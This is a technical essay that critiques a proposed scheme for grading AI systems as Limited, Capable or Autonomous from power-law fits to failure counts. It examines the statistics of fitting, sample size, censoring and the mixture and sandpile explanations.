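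A power-law fit to failure counts should be compared with at least the log-normal, the exponential, the power law with a cut-off and the stretched exponential (Weibull) distribution. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied runs of failure before a success among applicants for US health-research grants, founders of start-ups and terrorist organisations. The runs were longer than chance would produce and followed a Weibull distribution, in which the probability of at least n failures falls as exp(−(n/λ)^β), with β below 1. This distribution has a fat tail but a finite average. The result may not transfer to a fixed language model, which does not learn between attempts as people and organisations do, but it shows that long runs of failure need not follow a power law.

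The two tests would be easy to run on the counts of Zhan and colleagues. With this many counts, though, the first test would probably reject an exact power law, because large samples make even tiny departures detectable. Researchers in another field have long argued about whether such a rejection matters.

### The dispute over scale-free networks

A network is scale-free if the share of its members with k links falls as a power of k. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested the view, held by many network scientists for about twenty years, that most real networks are scale-free. They applied the tests above to 927 network data sets. Only 4 per cent met the strictest standard, which required a plausible fit, more than 50 observations in the tail, an exponent between 2 and 3, and no better-fitting rival in nearly all versions of the network. The loosest standard required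 only that no rival fit better than the power law in at least half of the versions, and 52 per cent met it, including the 4 per cent that met the strictest.

The main reply is that the standard is unrealistic. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, compare it to expecting Newton's laws to give perfect results on Earth, where there is friction. Even the best-known mathematical model of a scale-free network doesn't produce an exact power law. They prefer the definition that statisticians use:

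P(X ≥ x) = ℓ(x) x^(−(α−1))

Here ℓ(x) is any slowly varying function, such as a logarithm. This means that ℓ(tx)/ℓ(x) approaches 1 as x grows, for every fixed t. They applied three estimators that converge to the right exponent under this looser definition, and classed a network as power-law if all three gave an exponent below 5, a limit they describe as arbitrary. In a collection of 115 networks, 49 per cent of the undirected ones met this criterion.

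They also argue that no test can settle whether data follow a power law in this looser sense. At any sample size, some distributions that meet the definition will look as though they don't, and vice versa. *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence* (2020) adds that almost nothing is known about how fast any of these estimators converges. It concludes that the estimators can't support any hypothesis test, including the one Broido and Clauset used.

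The reply is persuasive, because a tester who only wants to compare two models can use the slope between 10 and 100 as a summary even if the curve is not exactly straight. Clauset and colleagues accept that for some purposes it is enough to know that a distribution has a heavy tail.

The looser definition concerns only what happens as x grows without limit and allows any shape below any fixed point, so a fit that stops at 100 can't establish the exponent in this sense. Suppose failure probabilities are proportional to x^(−2) ln x. This is a power law with α = 2 under the looser definition, yet its local exponent is 1.57 at 10 failures, 1.78 at 100 and 1.93 at a million. A fit that stops at 100 would give an exponent well below 2. This matters because Zhan and colleagues compare their slopes with 2 and 3, which are important boundaries because of what they imply about the far tail. The looser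 definition makes the slope easier to defend as a summary of the fitted range, but harder to use for that comparison.

### How many failures a fit needs

Suppose now that the power law is exactly right. Corral and Deluca's formula for the standard error in a closed range is

(1/√n) × [1/(α − 1)² − r^(α−1) (ln r)²/(1 − r^(α−1))²]^(−1/2)

For a window of 10 to 100, r is 0.1. If α = 2, the standard error of α is 1.70/√n, where n is the number of failure counts inside the window. A tester needs about 1,160 such counts to report α to within ±0.1, taking that margin as two standard errors.

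Few failure counts fall in the window. If the law holds from one failure upwards and α is 2, 61 per cent of the items that a model fails at least once have exactly one failure, and only 5.8 per cent have between 10 and 100. Getting 1,160 counts in the window therefore takes about 20,000 failed items. Treating the counts as continuous gives about 13,000, which is too low. If the model gets half of all items right first time, the test would need about 40,000 items.

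Most benchmarks are much smaller. HumanEval, one of the coding sets that Zhan and colleagues used, has 164 problems, and the GSM8K test set has 1,319. The 15 sets in the Jais 3 audit average about 4,600 items each. If a model failed half of 4,600 items at the first attempt, about 133 would fall in the window, and an estimate of 2.0 would be uncertain by ±0.3. On HumanEval, the same model would have about five items in the window.

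Zhan and colleagues avoid this shortage by counting failures at each word. However, the standard error formulas assume that the counts are independent, and words from the same answer are not independent. A passage about an obscure subject or by a writer with an unusual style tends to be hard to predict throughout, so its second hundred words add less information than a hundred words from a different passage would.

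Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for this. If each answer supplies m counts and the correlation between counts from the same answer is ρ, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent counts by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The maximum-likelihood estimate depends on the average logarithm of the counts, so the rule applies to it approximately. If 58 answers supply 20 counts each in the window, 1,160 in all, and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The data then carry about as much information as 400 independent counts, and the uncertainty is ±0.17 instead of ±0.1. Longer answers increase the loss. With 200 counts per answer and the same ρ, the factor is about 21.

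The safest remedy is to resample whole answers. The tester draws answers at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test, refits α, and repeats this about a thousand times. The spread of the refitted values is a fair estimate of the uncertainty in α, because counts from the same answer stay together. The goodness-of-fit test should also use this resampling instead of independent draws, which make it reject power laws too often.

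### Items still unsolved at the attempt limit

A tester who samples complete answers has to limit the number of attempts per item. If the limit is 100 and an item is still unsolved, its failure count is censored, meaning that it is known only to be at least 100. In the physics audit described earlier, nearly half of the counts were censored, and none of the known counts was close to the window.

Unsolved items have no failure count to enter into the formula, but dropping them makes the tail look thinner and the estimate of α too high, because they have the longest runs of failure. Recording them as exactly 100 failures still overestimates α, but by less.

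The correct method uses what the tester knows about each item. A solved item contributes the probability of its exact count, and an unsolved one contributes the probability of a count at least as large as the limit. Clauset and colleagues supply both expressions for whole-number power laws. With an attempt limit of m and c unsolved items, the likelihood is

L(α) = ∏ [x_i^(−α)/ζ(α, x_min)] × [ζ(α, m)/ζ(α, x_min)]^c

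where the product runs over the solved items with at least x_min failures. In the continuous approximation, the best α has a simple form:

α̂ = 1 + d / [Σ ln(x_i/x_min) + c ln(m/x_min)]

Here d is the number of solved items in the tail. Each unsolved item adds to the total in the denominator but not to d, so it lowers α.

If 1,000 items each have at least 10 failures, the true α is 2 and the limit is 100 attempts per item, about 900 items will be solved within the limit and about 100 will not. The estimate of α depends heavily on how the tester treats those 100.

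| Treatment of the 100 unsolved items | Estimated α |
|---|---|
| Left out | 2.34 |
| Recorded as exactly 100 failures | 2.11 |
| Entered as 100 or more failures | 2.00 |

A fit for a closed window, such as Corral and Deluca's, can leave out the unsolved items without bias if the window ends at or below the attempt limit. However, the estimate is less precise, and in this example its standard error would be 0.057, compared with 0.033 for the censored likelihood.

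The censored likelihood is valid only if the limit doesn't depend on how the attempts on an item are going. If a tester gives up early on items that look hopeless, the formula will be wrong. The likelihood also counts every unsolved item as part of the tail, even if it is unsolved only because its reference answer is wrong. Adding 50 such items to the 100 unsolved ones above would lower the estimate from 2.00 to 1.89.

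## What the exponent says about the average and the spread of failures

A power law that continues without limit has a finite average only if its exponent α is above 2, and a finite variance, the usual measure of spread, only if α is above 3. Zhan and colleagues therefore put an α of 1.9 and an α of 2.1 in different classes, although many tests are too small to distinguish the two values.

### Where the thresholds come from

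The average failure count is the sum of every possible count multiplied by its probability. If P(X = x) = Cx^(−α), that is

E[X] = C Σ x · x^(−α) = C Σ x^(1−α)

Whether this sum is finite depends on how much the large counts add. Divide the counts into ranges of 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on. Each range has ten times as many whole numbers as the one before, but its terms are 10^(1−α) times as large, so it adds 10^(2−α) times as much to the total. With α = 2.5, each range adds about a third as much as the last, and the total is finite. With α = 2, every range adds the same amount, and with α = 1.7, each adds twice as much as the last, so in both cases the total grows without limit.

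The variance depends on the squares of the counts, so each count x contributes an extra factor of x compared with the average. Each tenfold range of counts then adds 10^(3−α) times as much as the one before, so the variance is finite only if α is above 3.

Newman reaches the same thresholds by integration, treating the counts as continuous, and gives the values above them:

E[X] = (α − 1)/(α − 2) × x_min

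E[X²] = (α − 1)/(α − 3) × x_min²

The variance is the average of the squared failure count minus the square of the average count. With x_min = 1, the average count is 3 when the exponent α is 2.5 and 11 when α is 2.1.

Any real set of failure counts has a finite average, but when the formula gives an infinite average, the average of one sample is no guide to the average of the next, because a single huge count can change it completely. According to Newman, the largest of n values grows as n^(1/(α−1)). Among 1,000 failed items, the largest count is typically around 16 if α is 3.5, around 100 if α is 2.5 and around 19,000 if α is 1.7. In the last case, that one item adds 19 to the average, and a test with ten times as many items would probably have an average nearly three times as high. Corral and Deluca point out a similar effect in earthquake energies, where the Sumatra-Andaman earthquake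 of 2004 contributed much more to the average than all previously recorded earthquakes.

When the exponent is between 2 and 3, the average settles as the sample grows, but slowly. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) notes that the standard central limit theorem fails in this range, so the usual error bars around an average are wrong.

### The three levels

Zhan and colleagues use the two thresholds to define three levels of intelligence.

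| Level | α | Average failures | Variance | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 2 or below | Infinite | Infinite | Comparable to trying every possible answer blindly |
| Capable | Above 2, up to 3 | Finite | Infinite | Can solve the task, but too unpredictable to leave alone |
| Autonomous | Above 3 | Finite | Finite | Finds solutions reliably and may work unsupervised |

They give two reasons why only the third level permits unsupervised operation. First, they consider the cost affordable and predictable only at that level. Second, an Autonomous system could improve itself by finding correct answers through trial and error and then training on them, without anyone supplying the answers.

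Zhan and colleagues extend the self-improvement argument to reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries out solutions and receives a reward when it succeeds. They hold that this training is infeasible at the Limited level because it would require infinite resources. They attribute the success of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained this way on mathematics and code, to current models approaching the Capable level in those two areas.

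This explanation weakens the case for a threshold at α = 2. In an unbounded power law, the average is infinite at both α = 1.1 and α = 1.9, so a model should gain nothing as its α approaches 2. If training becomes practical before α reaches 2, the resources it requires must fall gradually as α rises, rather than drop from infinite to finite at 2.

### Results by domain

The systems in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and the paper appeared in February 2025. The newest language models among them were Qwen2.5, DeepSeek V2 and Llama 3, with up to about 72 billion parameters, so the results can't be used to judge the much stronger models released since.

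| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | From Limited to nearly Autonomous, depending on the method |
| Classifying images and matching them to captions | Limited; α about 1.7 or below for matching |
| Text search | Limited; α below 2 |
| Recommending products, films, games, books, music and places | Limited; α below 1 |
| Coding | Mostly Limited, but closest to Capable |
| Competition mathematics | Limited, approaching Capable |
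| School arithmetic, question answering and general writing | Limited |

Only the digit test produced all three levels. Zhan and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and averaged the results over ten random seeds (random starting points for training). The simplest, a linear classifier, was Limited. A multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network, was Capable. A convolutional network, which detects local features such as edges and combines them, came close to Autonomous. The researchers conclude that a system reaches a higher level if its design suits the task better.

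Accuracy could produce the same ranking. There are ten digits, so the failure count cannot exceed 9. At 9 failures, the x^(−2) boundary between Limited and Capable is 1/81, or about 1.2 per cent. A classifier that misreads fewer than 1.2 per cent of digits therefore has every point below that boundary, even if it ranks the correct digit last whenever it is wrong. If it misreads fewer than about 0.14 per cent, every point is in the Autonomous region. Convolutional networks are usually the most accurate of the three on this task.

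For search, the paper compared an older keyword-matching method with neural models of increasing complexity. The more complex models had higher decay rates. They came closest to Capable on an artificial task, finding the Wikipedia article for a given title, and were much further away on real queries. Zhan and colleagues infer that a document not ranked first "is likely to be ranked at the end of the list".

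If the number of wrong documents ranked above the right one follows a power law with exponent α = 1.5, starting from one, the right document is in second place for 38 per cent of the queries that the system misses at first, and between second and eleventh place for about three quarters of them. The average is high because the right document is thousands of places down for a small share of queries.

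In coding, a few points for models of around 70 billion parameters crossed into the Capable region, but those at higher failure counts stayed in the Limited region. All the models were Limited throughout the writing tests, which covered nine languages and a range of subjects. These included French and Chinese legal codes, where the task was essentially to recall a published text. Larger models generally had a higher α, with diminishing gains in vision and question answering.

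### The Infinity Assumption

All of these experiments rank a finite list of candidates. A rank can't be larger than the list, so every average and variance is finite, whatever the value of α. Zhan and colleagues therefore adopt what they call the Infinity Assumption, which treats a failure count as infinite if it approaches the total number of possibilities. Their example is a monkey at a keyboard, which would eventually type the works of Shakespeare, but only after more attempts than anyone could ever make in practice. They compare the assumption to treating the sun as infinitely far away, so that its rays can be treated as parallel when we measure objects on Earth.

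The assumption can be checked by calculating the averages for a finite list. If the power law runs from 1 to a maximum N, the average number of failures on items with at least one is

E[X | X ≥ 1] = Σ x^(1−α) / Σ x^(−α)

with both sums running from 1 to N. The next table uses 150,000 candidates, roughly the vocabulary of Qwen2.5. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| α | Average failures | Standard deviation |
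|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | about 12,000 | about 27,500 |
| 1.5 | about 300 | about 3,800 |
| 1.7 | about 57 | about 1,400 |
| 2.0 | about 7.6 | about 300 |
| 2.5 | about 1.9 | about 24 |
| 3.0 | about 1.4 | about 3 |

The average number of failures falls smoothly as α rises, with no abrupt change at α = 2 or 3. At α = 1.7, well inside the Limited level, the average is 57. Trying the vocabulary in random order would produce about 75,000 failures on average, roughly 1,300 times as many. So under the assumption's definition, the average at α = 1.7 should count as finite.

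The boundary that matches the definition is closer to α = 1. When α is between 1 and 2, the average grows as N^(2−α), more slowly than the list itself, so for a long list it is a tiny share of an exhaustive search. The average remains a fixed share of the list only when α is below 1, as it was for the recommendation systems. With 10,000 products and α = 0.8, a system that misses at first would go through about 1,900 wrong products on average, compared with 5,000 for a random order, so "comparable to blind enumeration" is a fair description. Newman shows that an unbounded power law cannot have an exponent of 1 or less, because the probabilities would add up to infinity, so the recommendation results make sense only because the list of products is finite.

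The assumption that the number of attempts is effectively infinite does not hold for short lists. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a model can fail at most nine times per question, even if it always ranks the correct option last.

The best defence of an infinite average is that "infinite" stands for a loss too large for anyone to bear. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) defends such models for financial losses, even though the world's money is finite. It argues that they often fit the data better, and that imposing an upper limit can give unstable or misleading results. Its examples include losses from cyber attacks and nuclear accidents, with cumulative exponents of 0.6 to 0.7. Adding one gives an α of 1.6 to 1.7, about the same as for the best image-matching models.

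Others argue that the calculation should include a known upper limit. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) note in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* that the observed data often lie so far below the limit that a fit can't reveal it, which makes the average look infinite when it isn't. One of their examples is war deaths, which cannot exceed the world's population. They propose calculating the true average from the fitted tail and the limit, and *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the same method to pandemics.

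The St. Petersburg paradox, which Chen and Wang also discuss, shows how much a limit matters. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and receives 2^n dollars if that takes n tosses. The expected payoff is infinite, yet few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play. The payoffs have a tail with α = 2, so each doubling of the payoff adds the same amount, one dollar, to the average. If the bank can pay at most 2^30 dollars, about a billion, the expected payoff is only 31 dollars.

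Taleb and Cirillo's view is the stronger one for word ranks. The limit is known exactly and the tester has the rank of every word, so the tester doesn't need to infer the average from a slope. At α = 1.7, a million independent failed positions would give the average of 57 with a standard error of about 1.4. With 1,000 positions, the standard error would be about 45, and Chen and Wang's warning about unstable averages would apply.

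The Infinity Assumption is more reasonable for complete answers. With a vocabulary of 150,000, there are about 10^1035 possible texts of 200 words, and searching through a ranked list of them with α = 1.7 would take more than 10^310 attempts on average, far beyond any real limit on resources. But this conclusion assumes that the power law continues over more than a thousand orders of magnitude, and the fits cover only one order of magnitude.

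Between these extremes, the number of failures a user can tolerate depends on how much time or harm each one involves, which the exponent does not measure. Fifty-seven wrong guesses are trivial for a program that checks passwords, tiresome for someone reading search results and unacceptable for a surgeon.

### How often the model fails at all

In practice people give up after some number of attempts, so they need to know how many items will still be unsolved at that point. This depends on α and also on the share of items that the model gets wrong first time. If that share is ε and the power law holds from one failure upwards, the share of items with at least k failures is

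P(X ≥ k) = ε × k^(−(α−1))

Suppose model A initially fails on 10 per cent of items and has α = 2.5, while model B initially fails on 0.1 per cent and has α = 1.8. A is Capable and B is Limited. The table shows how many items per million each model leaves unsolved.

| Attempts allowed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | about 3,200 | about 160 |
| 100 | 100 | about 25 |
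| 720 | about 5 | about 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | about 0.6 |

B leaves fewer items unsolved for every budget below about 720 attempts. The two formulas are equal when k^0.7 = 100, or k ≈ 720. This crossover is sensitive to errors in the estimate of α. If B's exponent were 1.9 instead of 1.8, the crossover would be at about 2,150 attempts.

B also has the lower average unless the list has more than 400 million candidates. With 150,000 candidates, A makes about 0.26 failures per item and B about 0.05, counting the items that each solves immediately. The levels put A above B because, on an infinite list, A's average would be finite and B's would be infinite.

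Most people asking a question would prefer B, but A is better for some users. For example, a mathematician running an automatic proof search might be able to make 10,000 attempts at each theorem, and would then have about six times as many unsolved theorems with B as with A.

Zhan and colleagues regard it as an advantage that their measure ignores the items a model gets right first time. They argue that concentrating on difficult cases makes it a better guide to whether a system can be trusted in error-sensitive work, such as autonomous driving. Driving is an odd example, because a car can't try again after hitting a pedestrian. A's first response would be wrong 100 times as often as B's, and that matters far more than how many further responses each would need. The measure may still help engineers diagnose the errors, since a car that ranked the right manoeuvre second is probably easier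 to fix than one that ranked it fiftieth.

### Whether a finite variance justifies autonomy

A finite variance is most useful when errors are harmless and checking is easy and reliable. For example, when a program writes code in an isolated environment and runs a complete set of tests on each version, its failures waste only computing time. A finite variance then keeps the average computing time per job in a large batch close to the long-run average.

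A system with a finite variance can still fail too many times to be practical. If a system failed exactly one million times on every item, its average would be finite and its variance would be zero, so it would be Autonomous by definition, although hardly anyone could use it in practice. To judge whether a system is practical, a tester has to look at the number of attempts itself, for example the number that is enough for 99 per cent of items.

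Real checkers make mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts 1 per cent of wrong ones. If an item has X failures, the chance that the checker accepts at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^X, which is about 2 per cent after two failures and 63 per cent after a hundred. Long runs of failure then risk delivering a wrong answer as well as taking many attempts, so a higher α does help. But the failure rate on the first attempt still matters more in the example above. With this checker, A would deliver a wrong answer on about 2,300 items per million and B on about 70.

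When nobody can check the answers, as with a forecast that someone must act on today, the system delivers its first attempt. Its error rate is then ε, which is 10 per cent for A and 0.1 per cent for B, and α has no effect on it.

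## Why failure counts look like power laws

Failure counts can fall along a straight line on a log-log plot because a test mixes easy and hard items, or because many different words could plausibly come next in a text. Zhan and colleagues instead attribute the line to a process from physics in which small disturbances set off avalanches, and they infer from this that current models imitate without understanding. But a line that comes from the mix of items, or from the variety of human wording, is not evidence about whether models understand.

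### A mixture of easy and hard items

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues had language models attempt mathematics and coding problems many times each and measured pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. As Schaeffer and colleagues recount, the negative logarithm of pass@k fell roughly as k^(−b). Once a model has solved most of the problems, this negative logarithm nearly equals the unsolved share, 1 − pass@k, so the unsolved share also falls roughly as k^(−b). The exponent b is called the coverage exponent.

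A single problem with success probability p can't produce a power law, because the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted this chance for each of 128 competition mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that testers tried to get models to answer, and every curve was exponential.

This check may be weaker evidence of independence than it looks. Brown and colleagues calculated pass@k with a standard formula that uses the number of successes on an item and ignores their order. If Schaeffer and colleagues also used this formula for single items, the curves would be close to exponential even if the attempts were not independent. A better reason to assume independence is that each attempt starts afresh.

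Averaging can turn these exponentials into a power law. Suppose a test has 900 items with p = 0.5, 90 with p = 0.05, 9 with p = 0.005 and one with p = 0.0005. On average, about 64 items remain unsolved after 10 attempts, 7 after 100 and 0.7 after 1,000. The number of unsolved items in each group falls exponentially, but as one group is solved, the next harder group, which is a tenth of the size, makes up most of what is left. The total therefore falls about tenfold for every tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with b = 1.

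Psychologists found the same effect in learning curves long before language models existed. When learners' errors fall exponentially at different rates, the average across learners falls more slowly and can look like a power law. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) starts from a similar model of machine learning by Hutter (2021). In Hutter's model, the error on each feature of the data falls exponentially with more training examples, but the average error follows a power law because rare features take much longer to learn.

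### The share of very hard items

Schaeffer and colleagues prove exactly when a mixture gives a power law. Let f(p) be the density of success probabilities across the items. If f(p) is close to Cp^(b−1) when p is near zero, then for large k

1 − pass@k ≈ C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: if the unsolved share falls as k^(−b), the density near zero must be proportional to p^(b−1).

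After k attempts, nearly all items with p well above 1/k have been solved. The unsolved items are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and their share is the integral of Cp^(b−1) from 0 to 1/k, or (C/b)k^(−b). The shape of f(p) at larger p affects accuracy but not the exponent.

The failure decay rate α follows from the same theorem. An item has exactly k failures if k attempts fail and the next one succeeds, which has probability p(1 − p)^k. Averaging over items gives

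P(X = k) = ∫ p(1 − p)^k f(p) dp ≈ C Γ(b + 1) k^(−(b+1))

The extra factor of p turns p^(b−1) into p^b, which raises the exponent by one and confirms that α = b + 1.

The thresholds at α = 2 and α = 3 correspond to conditions on the averages of 1/p and 1/p² across items. An item's average failure count is 1/p − 1, so the average over all items is finite only if the average of 1/p is finite. An item's average squared failure count is (1 − p)(2 − p)/p², so the variance is finite only if the average of 1/p² is finite.

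| α | b | Density of items near p = 0 | Average of 1/p | Average of 1/p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Below 1 | Rises without limit | Infinite | Infinite |
| 2 | 1 | Levels off above zero | Infinite | Infinite |
| Above 2, up to 3 | Above 1, up to 2 | Falls to zero, no faster than p | Finite | Infinite |
| Above 3 | Above 2 | Falls to zero faster than p | Finite | Finite |

So for sampled attempts, whether a model counts as Limited, Capable or Autonomous depends entirely on how many items it almost never solves.

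The data fit this account fairly well. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the measured success probabilities had tails near zero that looked like power laws. The one exception was Meta's Llama 3 8B in the tests with harmful requests, where the testers' success rate rose faster than any power law allows. They succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the rise.

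The density near zero matters most and is the hardest to measure. With 10,000 attempts per item, a tester can't distinguish a p of one in a million from a p of zero. Schaeffer and colleagues count the items below the limit of measurement and fit a curve that puts the same share of items there. This also improves forecasts, but the shape of the curve below the limit is an assumption. A finite test set also can't follow a power law forever, because it has a hardest solvable item. Once only that item is left, the unsolved share falls exponentially.

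The theorems don't explain why success probabilities should be distributed like this. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons: test designers deliberately spread the difficulty of their problems, and researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat pattern.

Long solutions could be another reason. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right with probability q, so that a solution of n steps succeeds with probability q^n. If solution lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of L steps, the share of items with a success probability below p is p^b, with

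b = 1/(L ln(1/q))

With an average of 20 steps and 95 per cent accuracy per step, α is about 1.97. Halving the error rate per step raises α to about 2.97. The power law in this example comes from combining two exponentials, and real solutions may not follow either.

### Success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1

The simplest case is a test where every success probability between 0 and 1 is equally common. The model's accuracy is then 50 per cent, and the integral has an exact solution:

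P(X = k) = 1/((k + 1)(k + 2))

For large k this is almost 1/k², so the true exponent is 2. But P(X = 10) is 1/132 and P(X = 100) is 1/10,302. On a log-log plot, a line through those two points gives an exponent of only 1.89, because the curve still bends slightly between them.

This bend can put a model in the wrong level. If the density is proportional to p^0.1 instead of flat, the true α is 2.1, so the average failure count is finite and the model is Capable. But the slope between 10 and 100 failures is about 1.98, which would make it Limited.

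### Items the model never solves

Some items have p = 0, for example because the reference answer is wrong. They are never solved, so the curve of the unsolved share flattens towards their share of the test. The table shows the evenly spread example with 2 per cent of the items impossible.

| Attempts | Unsolved, all items solvable | Unsolved, 2% impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 3.0% |
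| 1,000 | 0.10% | 2.1% |

The impossible items reduce the apparent b from 0.96 to 0.57 between 10 and 100 attempts, and from almost 1 to 0.15 between 100 and 1,000. Anyone who adds one to these slopes to get α will conclude that the model has a very heavy tail, although its performance on the solvable items has not changed.

A plot of exact failure counts doesn't have this problem, because an impossible item has no finite count to plot. Rank counts avoid it too, since every word in the vocabulary has a rank. For pass@k, Levi multiplies the curve by a constant, the highest share of items the model can solve. This separates the floor from the slope, but the two are hard to tell apart if the attempts stop before the curve levels off.

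### Levi's model and the problem of identifying a cause

Levi describes the difficulty of items with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. In terms of the success probability, its density is proportional to

p^(b−1) (1 − p)^(a−1)

Near zero this behaves like p^(b−1), so b is again the coverage exponent. A larger a makes high success probabilities rarer. Levi fitted the curve to the results of Brown and colleagues and found that b was typically about 0.35, with a between 2 and 20. These values give α = 1.35 and an average chance of failure of 85 to 98 per cent per attempt.

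The value of a does not affect the true exponent, but it strongly affects a fit over a limited range. With b = 0.35, the slope of the exact failure counts between 10 and 100 is about 1.25 if a is 2 and about 0.81 if a is 20. Failure counts from two such tests would appear to decay at very different rates, even though their tails have the same exponent.

Levi also shows that a quite different model fits nearly as well. In this version, all items are equally hard but the attempts are correlated, so k attempts are worth only

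1 + 1/2^κ + 1/3^κ + … + 1/k^κ

independent ones, where κ measures how quickly later attempts stop adding anything new. If κ = 1, the sum grows like ln k. With a failure probability of 0.7 per attempt, the unsolved share then falls as k^(−0.36), almost the same exponent as in the Beta fits.

A pass@k curve alone therefore can't show whether the items differ in difficulty or the attempts repeat each other, so one has to know how the attempts were made. Brown and colleagues sampled fresh attempts from the same prompt, which are independent, so mixed difficulty is the likelier explanation for their data. Correlation between attempts is more plausible when a system sees its earlier failures and keeps trying variations on the same wrong idea.

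### The range of plausible next words

The mixture theorems explain why power laws appear under repeated sampling, but Zhan and colleagues got their straight lines from word ranks. Those lines may largely reflect how many ways there are to continue a sentence.

The next word after "She left her keys on the" could be "table", "counter", "desk", "shelf" or any of dozens of others. If the writer chose "windowsill", even a reader who knows exactly how often people choose each word would guess several others first.

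This can be made precise for a calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match how often each word really comes next. If such a model gives its 50th-ranked word a probability of 0.2 per cent, that word is the right one 0.2 per cent of the time. Averaging over all the positions in a text gives

P(X = r − 1) = average probability of the word at rank r

The distribution of failure counts is the average of the model's sorted probabilities, so if those probabilities fall as a power law, the failure counts do too.

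Recent measurements suggest that next-word probabilities approximately follow a power law. In *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch*, Hu and Tang (2026) took more than 100,000 sets of next-word probabilities from Llama 3.1, using random Wikipedia articles as context, and fitted a power law to the top 12,825 words in each. The exponents clustered around 1.8, with an average R² of 0.923. The top five or so words often lay far from the fitted line, and the probabilities dropped much faster beyond rank 100,000.

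Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, measured the scores from which models calculate these probabilities. They tested ten models of up to 3 billion parameters on ten books and used the top 2,000 words at each position. The scores fell in proportion to the logarithm of the rank, so the probabilities follow a power law. The average exponents ranged from 1.41 to 1.70. The two models from the Qwen2.5 family, which Zhan and colleagues also used, had exponents of 1.56 and 1.66.

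A close fit to a straight line means little by itself. Narashiman and colleagues found that sorted random numbers from a bell curve fit about as well, as did the scores of an untrained model. The untrained model's exponent was only 0.2, and training raised it to about 1.6, so the slope reflects what the model has learned.

All these averages are below 2. If human language has an exponent below 2, even a perfect predictor of human text would be graded Limited. No system could do better with the same context, because ranking words by their true probabilities minimizes the share of items with k or more failures, for every k. The low grades for writing would then result from the task, and no larger model could reach the Autonomous level on it.

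This inference has three gaps. The models may not match human language. The scores match the true word probabilities exactly only if training has reached its theoretical optimum, as Narashiman and colleagues point out. The fits also cover the wrong range, since about 90 per cent of the ranks Hu and Tang used are above 1,000, far outside the window of 10 to 100.

The third gap is that an average of power laws does not have the average exponent. If half the positions in a text have an exponent of 1.4 and half have 2.2, the average exponent is 1.8, but the combined curve has a slope of about 1.5 between ranks 10 and 100. The positions with many plausible words supply most of the high counts.

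Plotting a model's average sorted probabilities alongside its actual failure counts for the same human text would help settle the matter. If the two curves agree, the failure counts add no information beyond the model's own probabilities.

The other is to have a model write a long text by sampling at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged, and then grade the same model on that text. The model is a perfect predictor of this text by construction, so if its α is still below 2, the test can grade a perfect predictor as Limited. Applying the result to human text would still require evidence that human wording is equally varied.

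The range of wording can't explain every low exponent. A multiple-choice question has one correct letter, so the α below 1 on MMLU-Pro must have another cause. But the range of wording would help explain why code and written mathematics came closer to the Capable level than prose did, since code and mathematics have stricter rules that leave fewer reasonable ways to continue.

### The sandpile account

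Zhan and colleagues explain their lines with self-organized criticality, a theory that Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced in 1987. It concerns systems that settle, without outside adjustment, into a state where a tiny disturbance can have effects of any size. Physicists have applied it to earthquakes and forest fires.

The standard model is a pile of sand on a grid. Grains fall one at a time onto the squares. When a square holds more than a set number of grains, it topples and passes grains to its neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains that reach the edge fall off. Most added grains do almost nothing, but a few cause avalanches across the whole grid, and avalanche sizes roughly follow a power law.

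In the analogy, each square is a concept and each link between neighbours is a connection between concepts. Adding a grain is a small change to a question, and the size of the avalanche is how much the correct answer changes. Zhan and colleagues argue that human tasks are this sensitive. In law, a small difference in what a suspect did can separate murder from manslaughter. Mathematicians proved Fermat's Last Theorem early for some small exponents, but the general case took centuries.

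They then suppose that a model answers a new question by recalling a similar one and searching outwards from the remembered answer. The further away the new answer is, the more attempts the search takes, so failure counts should follow the same power law as the avalanches. A system that understood the task could work out the answer directly, without failing. They conclude that current models rely on memorization and exploration.

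To support this, they simulated sandpiles in two, three and four dimensions. The avalanche sizes approximately followed a power law in each case, and the exponent rose with the number of dimensions. They compare this to the effect of model size, and suggest that a larger model has more paths between concepts and so finds new answers sooner.

The simulations show that sandpiles produce power laws, which physicists already knew. They contain no questions, answers or language models, so they can't show that a model's failures arise in the same way. Mixed difficulty and varied wording also predict a straight line, so finding one wouldn't favour the sandpile explanation over them.

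The exponents are a better test, and they count against the analogy. In the standard theory of the sandpile, the exponent for avalanche size rises with the number of dimensions but stays at 1.5 above four dimensions. Zhan and colleagues report exponents of around 1.7 for the best image-matching models and above 2 for some classifiers of handwritten digits. Adding dimensions cannot raise this sandpile's exponent to 2, let alone to the 3 that the Autonomous level requires.

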